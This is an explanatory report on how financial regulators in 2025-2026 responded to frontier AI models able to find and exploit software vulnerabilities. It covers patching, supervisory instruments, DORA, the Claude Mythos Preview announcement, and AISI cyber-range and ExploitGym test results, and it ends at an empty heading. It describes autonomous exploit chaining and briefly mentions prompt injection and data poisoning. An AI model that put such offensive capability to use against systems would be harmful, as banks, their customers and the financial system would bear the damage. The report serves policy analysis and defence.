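# Regulatory warnings about frontier AI cyber capabilities in the financial sector, 2025 to 2026

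## What are frontier AI models, and how do regulators oversee cyber risk in finance?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. They can read and write ordinary language and computer code. A model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, becomes an AI agent, which can carry out long tasks with little human direction. Models that write code well also have some skill at finding faults in it. Since April 2026, central banks, financial supervisors and international bodies have warned that the newest models can find and exploit software faults fast enough to endanger banks, and perhaps the financial system as a whole. The authorities issuing these warnings have quite different powers.

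The term "frontier AI model" has no single official definition. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) uses it for the most advanced models currently available. That paper was written for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that oversees the financial system as a whole, defines the term by what a model can do. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) covers any advanced general-purpose model that can materially affect cyber attack or defence. A model therefore keeps the label under the ESRB's definition when a better one appears, but loses it under the institute's, even though it is still as useful to an attacker as before.

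The ESRB adds that these models gained the ability to break code as a by-product of being trained to write it well. It infers that a model trained specifically to audit software would presumably do better still. The same ability can help defenders fix flaws and criminals exploit them. Developers have therefore put some of their strongest models under controlled access, releasing them only to vetted users, usually for defensive work.

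### The path of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker could use. Any moderately complex system has some. Finding a serious one in widely used commercial software has been slow work for highly skilled specialists, and the ESRB argues that banks could plan their defences around that slow pace.

Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability in a database program that many banks run. While the program's maker does not know of it, the flaw is a zero-day, and no patch (a software update that removes the vulnerability) exists. The researcher may not yet have an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage. Writing an exploit and adapting it to a particular target has traditionally taken additional time.

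A well-intentioned finder reports the flaw privately to the maker and withholds the details while the maker prepares a patch. This waiting period is a voluntary custom and often lasts 90 days for severe flaws. A leading example is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google. The maker has 90 days from the report to issue a patch. If it does, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If it doesn't, the team publishes when the 90 days end, though it may extend the deadline by up to 14 days if the maker asks. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the maker has seven days instead of 90.

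The deadline is meant to put pressure on makers, who were slow to produce patches before it existed. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that makers had fixed 1,629 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, while 60 had become public with no patch available.

When a component's maker releases a patch, it does not always reach users directly. Much software contains components that other companies or volunteers wrote, and the company that sells the finished product must build the repaired component into it before customers can install anything. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, named this delay the "upstream patch gap" and found that it significantly lengthens the life of a vulnerability. His examples were chips and their drivers, but a bank that buys its payment software also cannot install a repair until its supplier ships it. This is a form of third-party risk,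 the risk that a firm takes on through its suppliers of software, cloud services or AI.

Once a flaw is public, it usually receives a CVE (common vulnerabilities and exposures) record and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Under the current versions of CVSS, a score from 0.1 to 3.9 is low, from 4.0 to 6.9 medium, from 7.0 to 8.9 high, and from 9.0 upwards critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, publishes these scores. The NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk." The base score describes the flaw itself and does not account for where a given bank runs the program. A critical flaw on an isolated test machine may matter less than a medium one on a server that faces customers. A score can also be high because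 details are missing, since the NVD assumes the worst case where a maker withholds details and gives a 10 to a flaw published with no details at all.

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has analysed only some vulnerability records, and it does not routinely add its own severity score when the body that registered the flaw has already supplied one. NIST (2026) attributed the change to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. Most of that growth came before the models in the 2026 warnings existed, so there was already a shortage of people to sort through vulnerabilities.

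Another limit of severity scores that matters for AI is that they rate flaws one at a time, while an attacker can chain several into one attack. A first flaw might let an outsider run commands on a server as an ordinary user, and a second might let an ordinary user become an administrator. Each could be rated medium, but together they would give the attacker control of the server. Banks normally rank vulnerabilities by severity, likelihood of exploitation and expected impact, then fix the highest-ranked ones immediately and leave the rest for later. The ESRB worries that attackers could chain the flaws left for later.

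### Patching, and the race with attackers

A patch goes through further steps inside the bank. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), NIST guidance for organisations of every kind, describes them. Staff decide how urgent the patch is, schedule it, obtain it, check that it is authentic and test it. They then distribute and install it, restart whatever needs restarting and deal with side effects. Afterwards they verify that it has taken effect and keep checking that nobody has removed it.

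Each step can delay the patch. The bank may have to wait for a scheduled outage or update other programs that interact with the patched one. Some of its software may be so old that the maker will never issue a patch. In such cases, the bank can disable the vulnerable feature, isolate the system from the rest of the network, or accept the risk.

Souppaya and Scarfone describe a long-standing disagreement in the field over whether to install patches quickly or test them carefully first. Quick installation gives attackers less time but makes it more likely that a patch will break something, while careful testing does the reverse. Souppaya and Scarfone favour speed because an organisation can largely control a disruption caused by its own patching but can hardly control one caused by an intruder. The choice is harder for banks than for most organisations because a failed update can stop payments.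 Financial rules also require structured testing and approval of changes, which the ESRB acknowledges may slow urgent patching.

Attackers can learn from a patch by comparing the old and new versions of a program. The changed lines show them where the flaw was, and they can then write an exploit to use against anyone who has not yet installed the update. The time a firm has between learning of a vulnerability and its likely exploitation is called the remediation window. If attackers need 45 days to build the exploit, a bank that patches in 30 days is never exposed by this route, but if they need only one day, the same bank is exposed for 29 days. The ESRB describes an extreme case in which attackers can work backwards from a patch faster than any bank could test and install it. Supervisors' concern about frontier AI is mostly that attackers will need less time to build exploits while banks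 will take about as long as before to patch.

Even with a working exploit, an intruder usually has to steal passwords, move between systems, avoid detection and reach something of value, and each of these stages gives the bank a chance to notice the attack.

### The authorities

Central banks, such as the Bank of England, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of Japan, issue money, oversee payment systems and look after the stability of the financial system. Prudential supervisors, such as Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, check that individual firms are sound enough to meet their obligations. Conduct regulators, such as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, police how firms treat customers and markets. If a cyber attack shuts down a large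 bank's systems for three days, the central bank worries about payments, the prudential supervisor about the bank's losses and controls, and the conduct regulator about customers who cannot reach their money.

In practice, central banks and financial supervisors are not always separate. The Bank of England contains the UK's prudential supervisor, the ECB directly supervises the largest euro-area banks, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority carries out most central-banking tasks and also supervises banks.

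Other bodies look beyond individual firms to systemic risk, the risk that disruption spreads far enough to impair the whole financial system. The ESRB monitors this risk in the EU. It pays particular attention to financial market infrastructures, which are the payment, clearing and settlement systems that many firms share, because the financial system has few substitutes for them. The Financial Stability Board does comparable work among the world's larger economies.

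International bodies set common standards, with the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision covering banks and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors covering insurers. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together securities regulators, has issued cyber guidance for shared infrastructures jointly with the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures. These bodies' standards bind a firm only once a national or EU authority adopts them into its own rules. Crisanto and colleagues note that this guidance predates concerns about frontier AI and judge that it already covers much of what firms need to do.

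### How an authority warns

The table lists the instruments an authority can use to get firms to act, in rough order of force. Crisanto and colleagues collected responses to the new models in eleven jurisdictions and found every instrument in the table except a new binding rule.

| Form | Example | What it means for a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, at a roundtable on cybersecurity | No duty, but a sign of what supervisors will look at |
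| Private meeting | A liaison meeting of Japan's Financial Services Agency, finance ministry and central bank with the industry | No duty, but supervisors can press firms directly and discuss what they would not publish |
| Financial stability report | The Bank of Spain's report of spring 2026 | No duty; a considered view of risks to the whole system |
| Joint statement | The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and HM Treasury on frontier AI | Shared expectations under existing rules |
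| Letter to chief executives | The ECB's letter to banks | Goes to the people who answer for the firm; the supervisor can set a deadline and ask for evidence |
| Formal warning | The ESRB's warning on systemic risks from frontier AI | A formal legal instrument, with no penalty attached |
| Binding rule | The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Breach can bring penalties |

Most of the middle rows contain supervisory expectations, which are what a supervisor says firms should do under existing rules. These expectations are not new binding rules, but they still have practical effect. For example, a general rule may require a bank to manage its technology risk soundly. If the supervisor has said it considers a monthly patching cycle too slow, a bank that keeps to one will have to defend the choice at its next inspection.

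This ranking by force is therefore only approximate. The ESRB does not supervise banks, so its formal warning may influence a bank's managers less than a letter from the ECB, which will inspect the bank again. Similarly, a speech by the head of an agency that examines a firm every year can matter more to the firm than a report from an agency that never examines it.

### Operational resilience and DORA

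Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep critical services running, or restore them, through disruption. Planning for it assumes that some attacks will succeed and some systems will fail despite precautions. Under the Basel Committee's principles, a bank identifies its critical operations, such as payments, maps the people, systems and suppliers each one depends on, and regularly tests whether it could continue without them. Insurance supervisors also expect firms to set impact tolerances, or limits on how much disruption to a service they are willing to accept. This approach suits threats that move faster than firms can patch, because it does not rely on fixing every vulnerability in time. The map must be accurate, because a bank cannot prepare for the failure of a shared supplier it has overlooked.

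The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, turns this idea into law across the EU. Earlier EU rules often dealt with technology risk by requiring firms to hold capital against it, which can absorb a loss but cannot restart a payment system. DORA, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), addresses a sector of about 22,000 financial firms and has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 3, in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, defines digital operational resilience as a firm's ability to build, assure and review its operational integrity and reliability, including through services bought from outside technology suppliers. According to the EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, a firm's management body is responsible for its technology risk. Firms must report major incidents to their supervisor, test their systems,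 and write each side's rights and obligations into contracts with technology suppliers. Under Article 26, firms that supervisors select on criteria such as systemic importance and risk profile must also undergo penetration testing at least every three years, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, can designate a technology supplier as critical to the sector, inspect it, even outside the EU, and issue recommendations to it. National authorities can penalise financial firms that break the rules. DORA also requires firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB cautions that these registers may miss dependencies further down the supply chain, including open-source components in which a single flaw could expose many banks at once.

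## What did regulators warn of in 2025, and what changed in April 2026?

Financial authorities writing about AI and cyber attacks in 2024 and 2025 mostly expected AI to help criminals do familiar things better, such as writing convincing phishing messages (which trick readers into giving up a password or opening a harmful file), imitating a customer's voice, or producing more malware (software built to do damage). They also worried about attacks on the AI systems that banks were installing. The main international statements of 2025 barely covered the possibility that a model could find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write the exploit by itself. In April 2026, that possibility became the main topic of discussion within about a week.

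### The warnings of 2024 and 2025

New York's Department of Financial Services gave an early warning on 16 October 2024, when it wrote to the firms it regulates about the cyber risks of AI. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *NYDFS Issues Industry Letter on Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the letter's threats, including social engineering (deceiving staff into handing over money or access) and cyber attacks that AI makes stronger. The department meant the letter to help firms apply its existing cybersecurity regulation and added no requirements, but Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter* (2024) still advised companies to pay attention.

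A month later the Financial Stability Board named cyber risk as one of four ways AI could add to systemic risk. The others were dependence on a few technology suppliers, many firms using models that behave alike, and models that firms do not properly understand. The board expected language models to make attackers more capable and so increase the "frequency and impact" of attacks. It also expected banks' own use of AI to give attackers more targets.

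In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, wrote in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI could make attacks more sophisticated and more numerous. It described deepfakes and highly personal messages that could fool employees or customers. It also described attacks on AI systems themselves, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text that makes it reveal confidential information.

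The committee already saw that such attacks might become systemic, because a weakness in an AI model used by many large firms would expose all of them. But it also expected AI to help defenders, foresaw a technological "arms race" between firms and criminals, and judged the overall effect on financial stability uncertain. Meanwhile, a joint task force of UK authorities and firms was writing scenarios in which criminals used generative AI against the sector. It considered, among other things, how criminals might get past security and authentication checks on a large scale.

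The most direct statement of 2025 came from the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors. The September statement, which the UK government published on 6 October, covers how defenders and attackers can use AI, and how AI systems can themselves be attacked. The group expected attackers to use phishing messages and deepfakes tailored to each victim, and malware that changes as it runs to avoid detection by security software.

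Under the heading "Automated Exploit Development," the group described a more modest threat than the heading suggests or than people feared in 2026. It wrote that AI techniques could "assist attackers" by searching networks, software packages and libraries. This would speed up reconnaissance, the stage at which an intruder works out what a target runs, but somebody would still have to find a flaw and write the exploit.

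The group expected AI to help defenders detect software vulnerabilities, predict system failures and decide which patches to install first. It also wrote in general terms that AI could let attackers exploit vulnerabilities faster and more widely, which was the closest it came to the later warnings. It suggested seven questions for firms to consider, on matters such as governance, data, logging and proof of identity, but none about how quickly a firm can patch. Firms had no duty to answer them, because the group stated that it was not setting guidance or regulatory expectations.

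On 10 October 2025, the Financial Stability Board published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, a study of how authorities could monitor AI. The board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It concluded that their monitoring was still at an early stage. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often.

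The board proposed four indicators for cyber risk: AI-related attacks on the financial sector, internal AI incidents at firms, AI incidents at their suppliers, and uses of AI in defence. An authority relying on these would learn only after an attack that attackers had become stronger. None of them covers news that a developer has built a model able to find flaws in an operating system.

Regulators' warnings had changed little by the end of 2025. According to *BOE Sees Increased Financial Stability Risks* (Commons, 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of 2 December 2025 attributed a higher likelihood of cyber attacks to geopolitical tension and cited AI as a reason why technology shares looked overpriced. The ECB's priorities for supervising banks from 2026 to 2028 did include AI, but the ECB (2026) later explained that this meant the risks of banks' own use of it.

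The Bank later dated the increase in risk to around the time of that December report. According to UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, the Financial Policy Committee found in July 2026 that advances in frontier AI "since December 2025" had raised the risks to financial stability. If so, the risks were growing for some months before regulators reacted.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

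On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer based in San Francisco, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company decided this because it had concluded that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities." It would instead let selected organisations use the model for defence, under a programme also called Project Glasswing. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the launch partners.

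Anthropic wrote that over a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering, and had also written many exploits.

The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. An attacker could crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. In the third case, the model found several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and chained them together so that an ordinary user could take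 complete control of the machine.

These examples contradicted two assumptions that had seemed safe in 2025: that old, heavily tested software had few serious flaws left, and that combining several flaws into one attack required a skilled person. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) noted that none of Anthropic's examples related specifically to financial institutions. The closest was a browser attack that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The concern for banks was that they and their customers use the same operating systems, browsers and components as everyone else.

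Outsiders could check only part of this in April. The makers of the software had patched the flaws in the three examples, so anyone could examine them. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from a document. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had already written it in April. The hash is not evidence that a flaw is serious or even real. Anthropic's own statement was therefore the main support for the figure of "thousands", and the company intended to charge participants for the model once their free credits ran out.

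Within days, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an independent evaluation. The institute had early access to the model and had been tracking AI cyber capabilities since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. On that account, Mythos looks like a large step on an existing trend, and financial regulators changed their minds more suddenly than the models improved.

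### The meeting at the US Treasury

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury in Washington. Bloomberg broke the story two days later. Most of what the press reported about the meeting comes from anonymous sources.

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the guests were Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, and that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. They said the meeting was meant to make sure that banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Some of the sources argued that Powell's presence pointed to a concern about systemic risk. People might otherwise have taken the meeting as part of the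 government's dispute with Anthropic, as the two were then in court because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on television, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He said the bankers were already in town for other meetings, so Bessent brought them to the Treasury and, with Powell, "went through the cyber risks." Hassett mentioned no instructions or deadline for the banks, but he told Fox News there was "definitely a sense of urgency." The Fed declined to comment, and the Treasury did not answer Reuters. On 15 April President Trump acknowledged the risks and backed government safeguards.

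Hassett also said in the interview that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials "have figured everything out." In its announcement, Anthropic instead said it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it mentioned the government only as a party to continuing discussions. Both accounts can be true, since a third Reuters source said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release. But the public record does not show whether the government asked for the delay or was only told of it.

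American officials had met the chief executives in person, a step regulators usually reserve for a crisis. Nothing in the 2025 statements had suggested that AI would prompt such a meeting within six months. Other countries followed within the week. Canada's finance ministry, the Bank of Canada and bank executives met on Friday 10 April to discuss cyber security, and a ministry spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic's model had come up. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* relays reports from 12 April that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury were in urgent talks with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and leading financial firms.

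### Bailey, the ECB and the spring meetings

On 14 April, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, spoke at Columbia University in New York, mainly about central bank independence. According to Schomberg and Bruce's *BoEs Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, he said the conflict in the Gulf had looked like the latest challenge until the news about Anthropic, which "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open." This became the most repeated phrase of the episode.

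Bailey added that regulators wanted to work out what the model meant, and that the question was how far it could identify vulnerabilities in other systems that attackers could use. He had not yet assessed the model himself. Six months earlier, the board he chaired had published a report that proposed counting incidents, and his remarks acknowledged that AI cyber capabilities had since advanced faster than regulators' monitoring of them.

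On 15 April, Reuters' *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model* (2026) reported that ECB supervisors were gathering information about Mythos and planned to ask banks how prepared they were. The report rests on one unnamed source, and an ECB spokesperson declined to comment. The source said the supervisors would ask through their regular contacts with bank staff and had scheduled no special meeting with top management. This was a quieter approach to banks than the American one. The Catalan newspaper Ara later also reported that the model had prompted European authorities to start gathering information on its risks.

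The same day, Britain's Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and Security Minister Dan Jarvis published a warning in an open letter to businesses of every kind. They called Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the government's AI Security Institute had tested before. Most other authorities who spoke that week had no tests of their own to cite.

Finance ministers, central bankers and regulators were by then in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a report from the Financial Times, says that until just over a week earlier most policymakers had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, strains in private credit and high government debt, but Mythos dominated their conversations. Bailey called it a very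 serious challenge. Dan Katz, deputy head of the IMF, said cyber risk would be essential to the international agenda for the next few months.

Officials in Washington told the newspaper they were alarmed because the model could chain several vulnerabilities together by itself, on a scale beyond human capacity. They considered this a fundamental change in the balance between attackers and defenders. The G7 group had not mentioned this ability in its statement. This ability also makes it risky for a bank to put off fixing moderate flaws.

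ECB President Christine Lagarde was more concerned with who would control such models. She described Anthropic as an example of a responsible company that had realised its product could be very good, but "really bad" in the wrong hands. She told Bloomberg TV that everyone wanted a framework to work within, but she did not think one existed. Her remark mainly concerns AI developers, over whom financial supervisors have almost no power.

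Others held back, including François-Louis Michaud, head of the European Banking Authority, which writes detailed rules for EU banks. He said his agency was still considering the right answer but was not starting from scratch, since it had been hiring cyber specialists after gaining the power to supervise key technology suppliers. Some European regulators and executives complained that they had been left uninformed, because most of them could not test the model. An executive at a large European bank said the matter was serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was "too early to know." Some regulators also doubted that governments could agree on a joint response while they disagreed on so much else. Bailey asked when to make rules, since rules made too early may miss their target or distort the technology, while rules made too late may come after matters are out of control.

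Several American banks were using the model, which gave them an advantage over most of the officials. Solomon told analysts on Monday 13 April that Goldman Sachs had it and was working with Anthropic and its security suppliers, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. Dimon said the next day that the model had shown "a lot more vulnerabilities need to be fixed." He was not a neutral source, because his bank was one of Anthropic's launch partners, but a bank has little to gain from announcing that its software has many flaws. Pick, at Morgan Stanley, called AI "our friend" and talked instead about productivity.

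The Bank of England was still working on its 2025 concerns in April 2026. On 16 April, two days after Bailey's remark in New York, a committee of British lawmakers published a letter from Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and described its simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that these tests would focus on herding, in which AI agents that trade in financial markets all move the same way. The joint task force that had been writing scenarios about generative AI, however, planned to discuss Mythos within two weeks.

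### Five claims that recur

Most of the April remarks were short and concerned a single model. Over the following months, authorities wrote about frontier AI in general and repeated five claims, though their confidence in each claim varied.

The first is that models now match or exceed skilled attackers. Kendall and Jarvis described the new models as becoming capable of "work that previously required rare expertise." This claim is weaker than Anthropic's comparison with all but the most skilled humans, and easier to defend. It can be true even if no model beats the best specialist. A criminal group that could never have hired a specialist becomes more dangerous if it can rent a fairly good substitute.

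Authorities also say that remediation windows are shrinking. In a June 2026 letter, the ECB wrote that AI meant that vulnerabilities "may be identified and exploited more quickly," and that the cost of each additional attack could fall. Faster exploitation gives banks less time to patch, while lower costs make it worthwhile for criminals to attack smaller firms and less valuable systems that they used to ignore. Bailey wrote in his July 2026 *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that firms must patch vulnerabilities faster.

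The claim that attackers will benefit first is harder to attribute to a regulator. Jim Zemlin gave the clearest early version of it. He heads the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software and was one of Anthropic's partners. According to American Banker's paraphrase, he warned of a dangerous transition in which threat actors "might gain an early advantage." The reasoning is that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and install it everywhere. Zemlin was also thinking of the volunteers who maintain open-source code without a large security team's budget.

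But Anthropic was giving defenders the model before anyone else, which should keep them ahead for as long as rivals and criminals have nothing comparable. Whether attackers gain first depends on how long that lead lasts and how much defenders can repair in the meantime. In 2025 the Bank of England declined to predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more. In August 2026 Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate threat to the global financial system. The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* describes his argument as mainly about the speed, scale and cost of attacks.

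Another claim is that shared technology makes the risk systemic. In its June letter, the ECB wrote of a greater risk of "systemic cyber incidents" affecting financial institutions. American Banker had explained in April that banks depend on a small number of cloud providers, and that regulators feared AI agents could exploit flaws at those providers on a large scale. In April 2025, the Bank of England had instead been concerned about banks all using the same AI model. After Mythos, even a bank that used no AI could be in danger, because it ran the same operating system or rented the same cloud service as its competitors.

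The last claim is that firms with weak basic security are most exposed. In 2025, by contrast, the G7's experts had thought that institutions short of AI expertise might be disproportionately vulnerable. UK Finance, summarising the Bank of England's report of July 2026, wrote that tests did not yet show that models could "reliably compromise well-defended targets." The AI Security Institute had similarly cautioned in April that the simulated networks it used to test Mythos had no active defenders. This is partly reassuring, since it means that familiar measures such as prompt patching and close monitoring still work.

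## What can the models do in tests?

Financial regulators have mostly relied on other people's tests of frontier models. The ESRB and two groups of authors at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) all cite results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both BIS groups also use Anthropic's own account of what Mythos Preview found, and one uses ExploitGym, a benchmark that academics built with help from AI developers. AISI's results mainly help show whether a model can do a skilled attacker's work. ExploitGym is better evidence of how quickly someone could turn a known flaw into an exploit.

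### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag test, a model must exploit one planted weakness to retrieve a hidden token. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a BIS staff bulletin, describes AISI's suite of 95 such tasks, which AISI sorts into four tiers by the experience a person would need. The easiest tier suits someone with a technical job, such as a data analyst, who knows little about security. The expert tier typically requires ten years or more in the field.

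No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 68.6% of its attempts at such tasks, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public on 23 April 2026, succeeded in 71.4%. AISI's first report on Mythos had put its success rate at 73%. These differences are too small to rank the two models. Only eight of the 70 tasks AISI uses to compare models over time are at expert level, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move the average by several points.

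The near-tie still matters to regulators because two companies reached about the same level within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* suggests that if the gains come from general progress in reasoning and coding, cyber risk may rise even when no developer is trying to build a hacking tool. In that case, restricting one company's model would delay the risk only briefly.

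### The two cyber ranges

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, but an intruder has to carry out dozens of steps in order and recover when one fails. To test whether models can do this, AISI built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses placed in them. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on the control system of a simulated power plant. Each step takes much more work than those in "The Last Ones", and Crisanto and colleagues estimate that an expert would need about 15 hours for the whole attack.

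Reported success counts for Mythos Preview differ because AISI tested two saved versions of the model. AISI's May results came from the newer one.

| Model | AISI report | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

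The earlier version's failure on "Cooling Tower" is only weak evidence that it could not attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before that equipment. The newer version's results worried AISI partly because they showed that a model's abilities can jump without a product launch, so a supervisor who watched only for announcements would have missed this jump.

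Crisanto and colleagues attribute the GPT-5.5 result to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for vetted security users, but AISI attributes it to the ordinary model. The discrepancy matters little, because OpenAI describes the variant as more willing to help with security work but does not describe it as substantially more capable.

The ESRB compares the best attempts of the new models with the average attempt of the old ones. It writes that the latest models can complete every step of the range, while models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, or 69%, and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leader on the test, averaged 16. The average still about doubled in a few months, but most attempts by the April version ended before it controlled the network.

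### How quickly the results improve

AISI tracks progress with a measure called a time horizon, which is the length of the longest capture-the-flag tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

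By then the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. The longest one takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The expert times are also uncertain, since AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

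The earlier trend is more robust. Dropping any one model from the data leaves the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar 4.2 months for general software tasks using results from METR, a research non-profit. But a later AISI study found that raising the token limit changes the measured rate of frontier progress, so a precise doubling time depends partly on how AISI set up the test.

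AISI's time horizon measures how long a task would take a human. A longer horizon is evidence that models can manage bigger pieces of work unaided, but it does not show how quickly they can produce an exploit, and a model with a longer horizon might even take longer over its hardest tasks. Crisanto and colleagues connect the doubling time with shorter remediation windows, reasoning that defenders will have less time if difficult tasks take less and less time, but AISI's measure does not show that models are completing tasks faster.

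### From a known flaw to a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) examined that question using 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 from widely used programs, 193 from the Linux kernel and 185 from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Academics designed the benchmark. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on it, gave access to models and helped run some of the experiments.

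For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable program, a description of the problem and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to produce an exploit that runs unauthorized code. To succeed, the model must retrieve a hidden token, and a second AI agent checks that it used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the flaws, or 17%, and GPT-5.5 for 120, or 13%. GPT-5.4 produced 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 15, so Anthropic's best score rose tenfold from one leading model to the next. Mythos did better on ordinary programs and the browser component, but GPT-5.5 produced more exploits for the Linux kernel, 22 to 12. Some low scores may understate a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but exploited only seven flaws, and it spent an average of 14 minutes per flaw, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

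ExploitGym puts a model in roughly the position of an attacker after a flaw becomes public. Mythos's successful runs took 55 minutes on average, which would leave a bank almost no time to fix the minority of flaws the model can exploit. Wang and colleagues withhold the patch by default, which makes the benchmark harder in one way than a real attack, where the attacker could study the patch for clues.

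In another way the test is much easier, because the counts of 157 and 120 come from runs with standard defences switched off, including ones that make a program's layout in memory unpredictable. Normal systems have many of these defences on, and Wang and colleagues found that enabling them cut success rates substantially but not to zero. Crisanto and colleagues reproduce the counts in a table that does not mention this condition, so a reader could easily mistake 17% for the share of everyday vulnerabilities that Mythos can exploit, which would be lower under ordinary conditions.

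### What Anthropic reports that Mythos found

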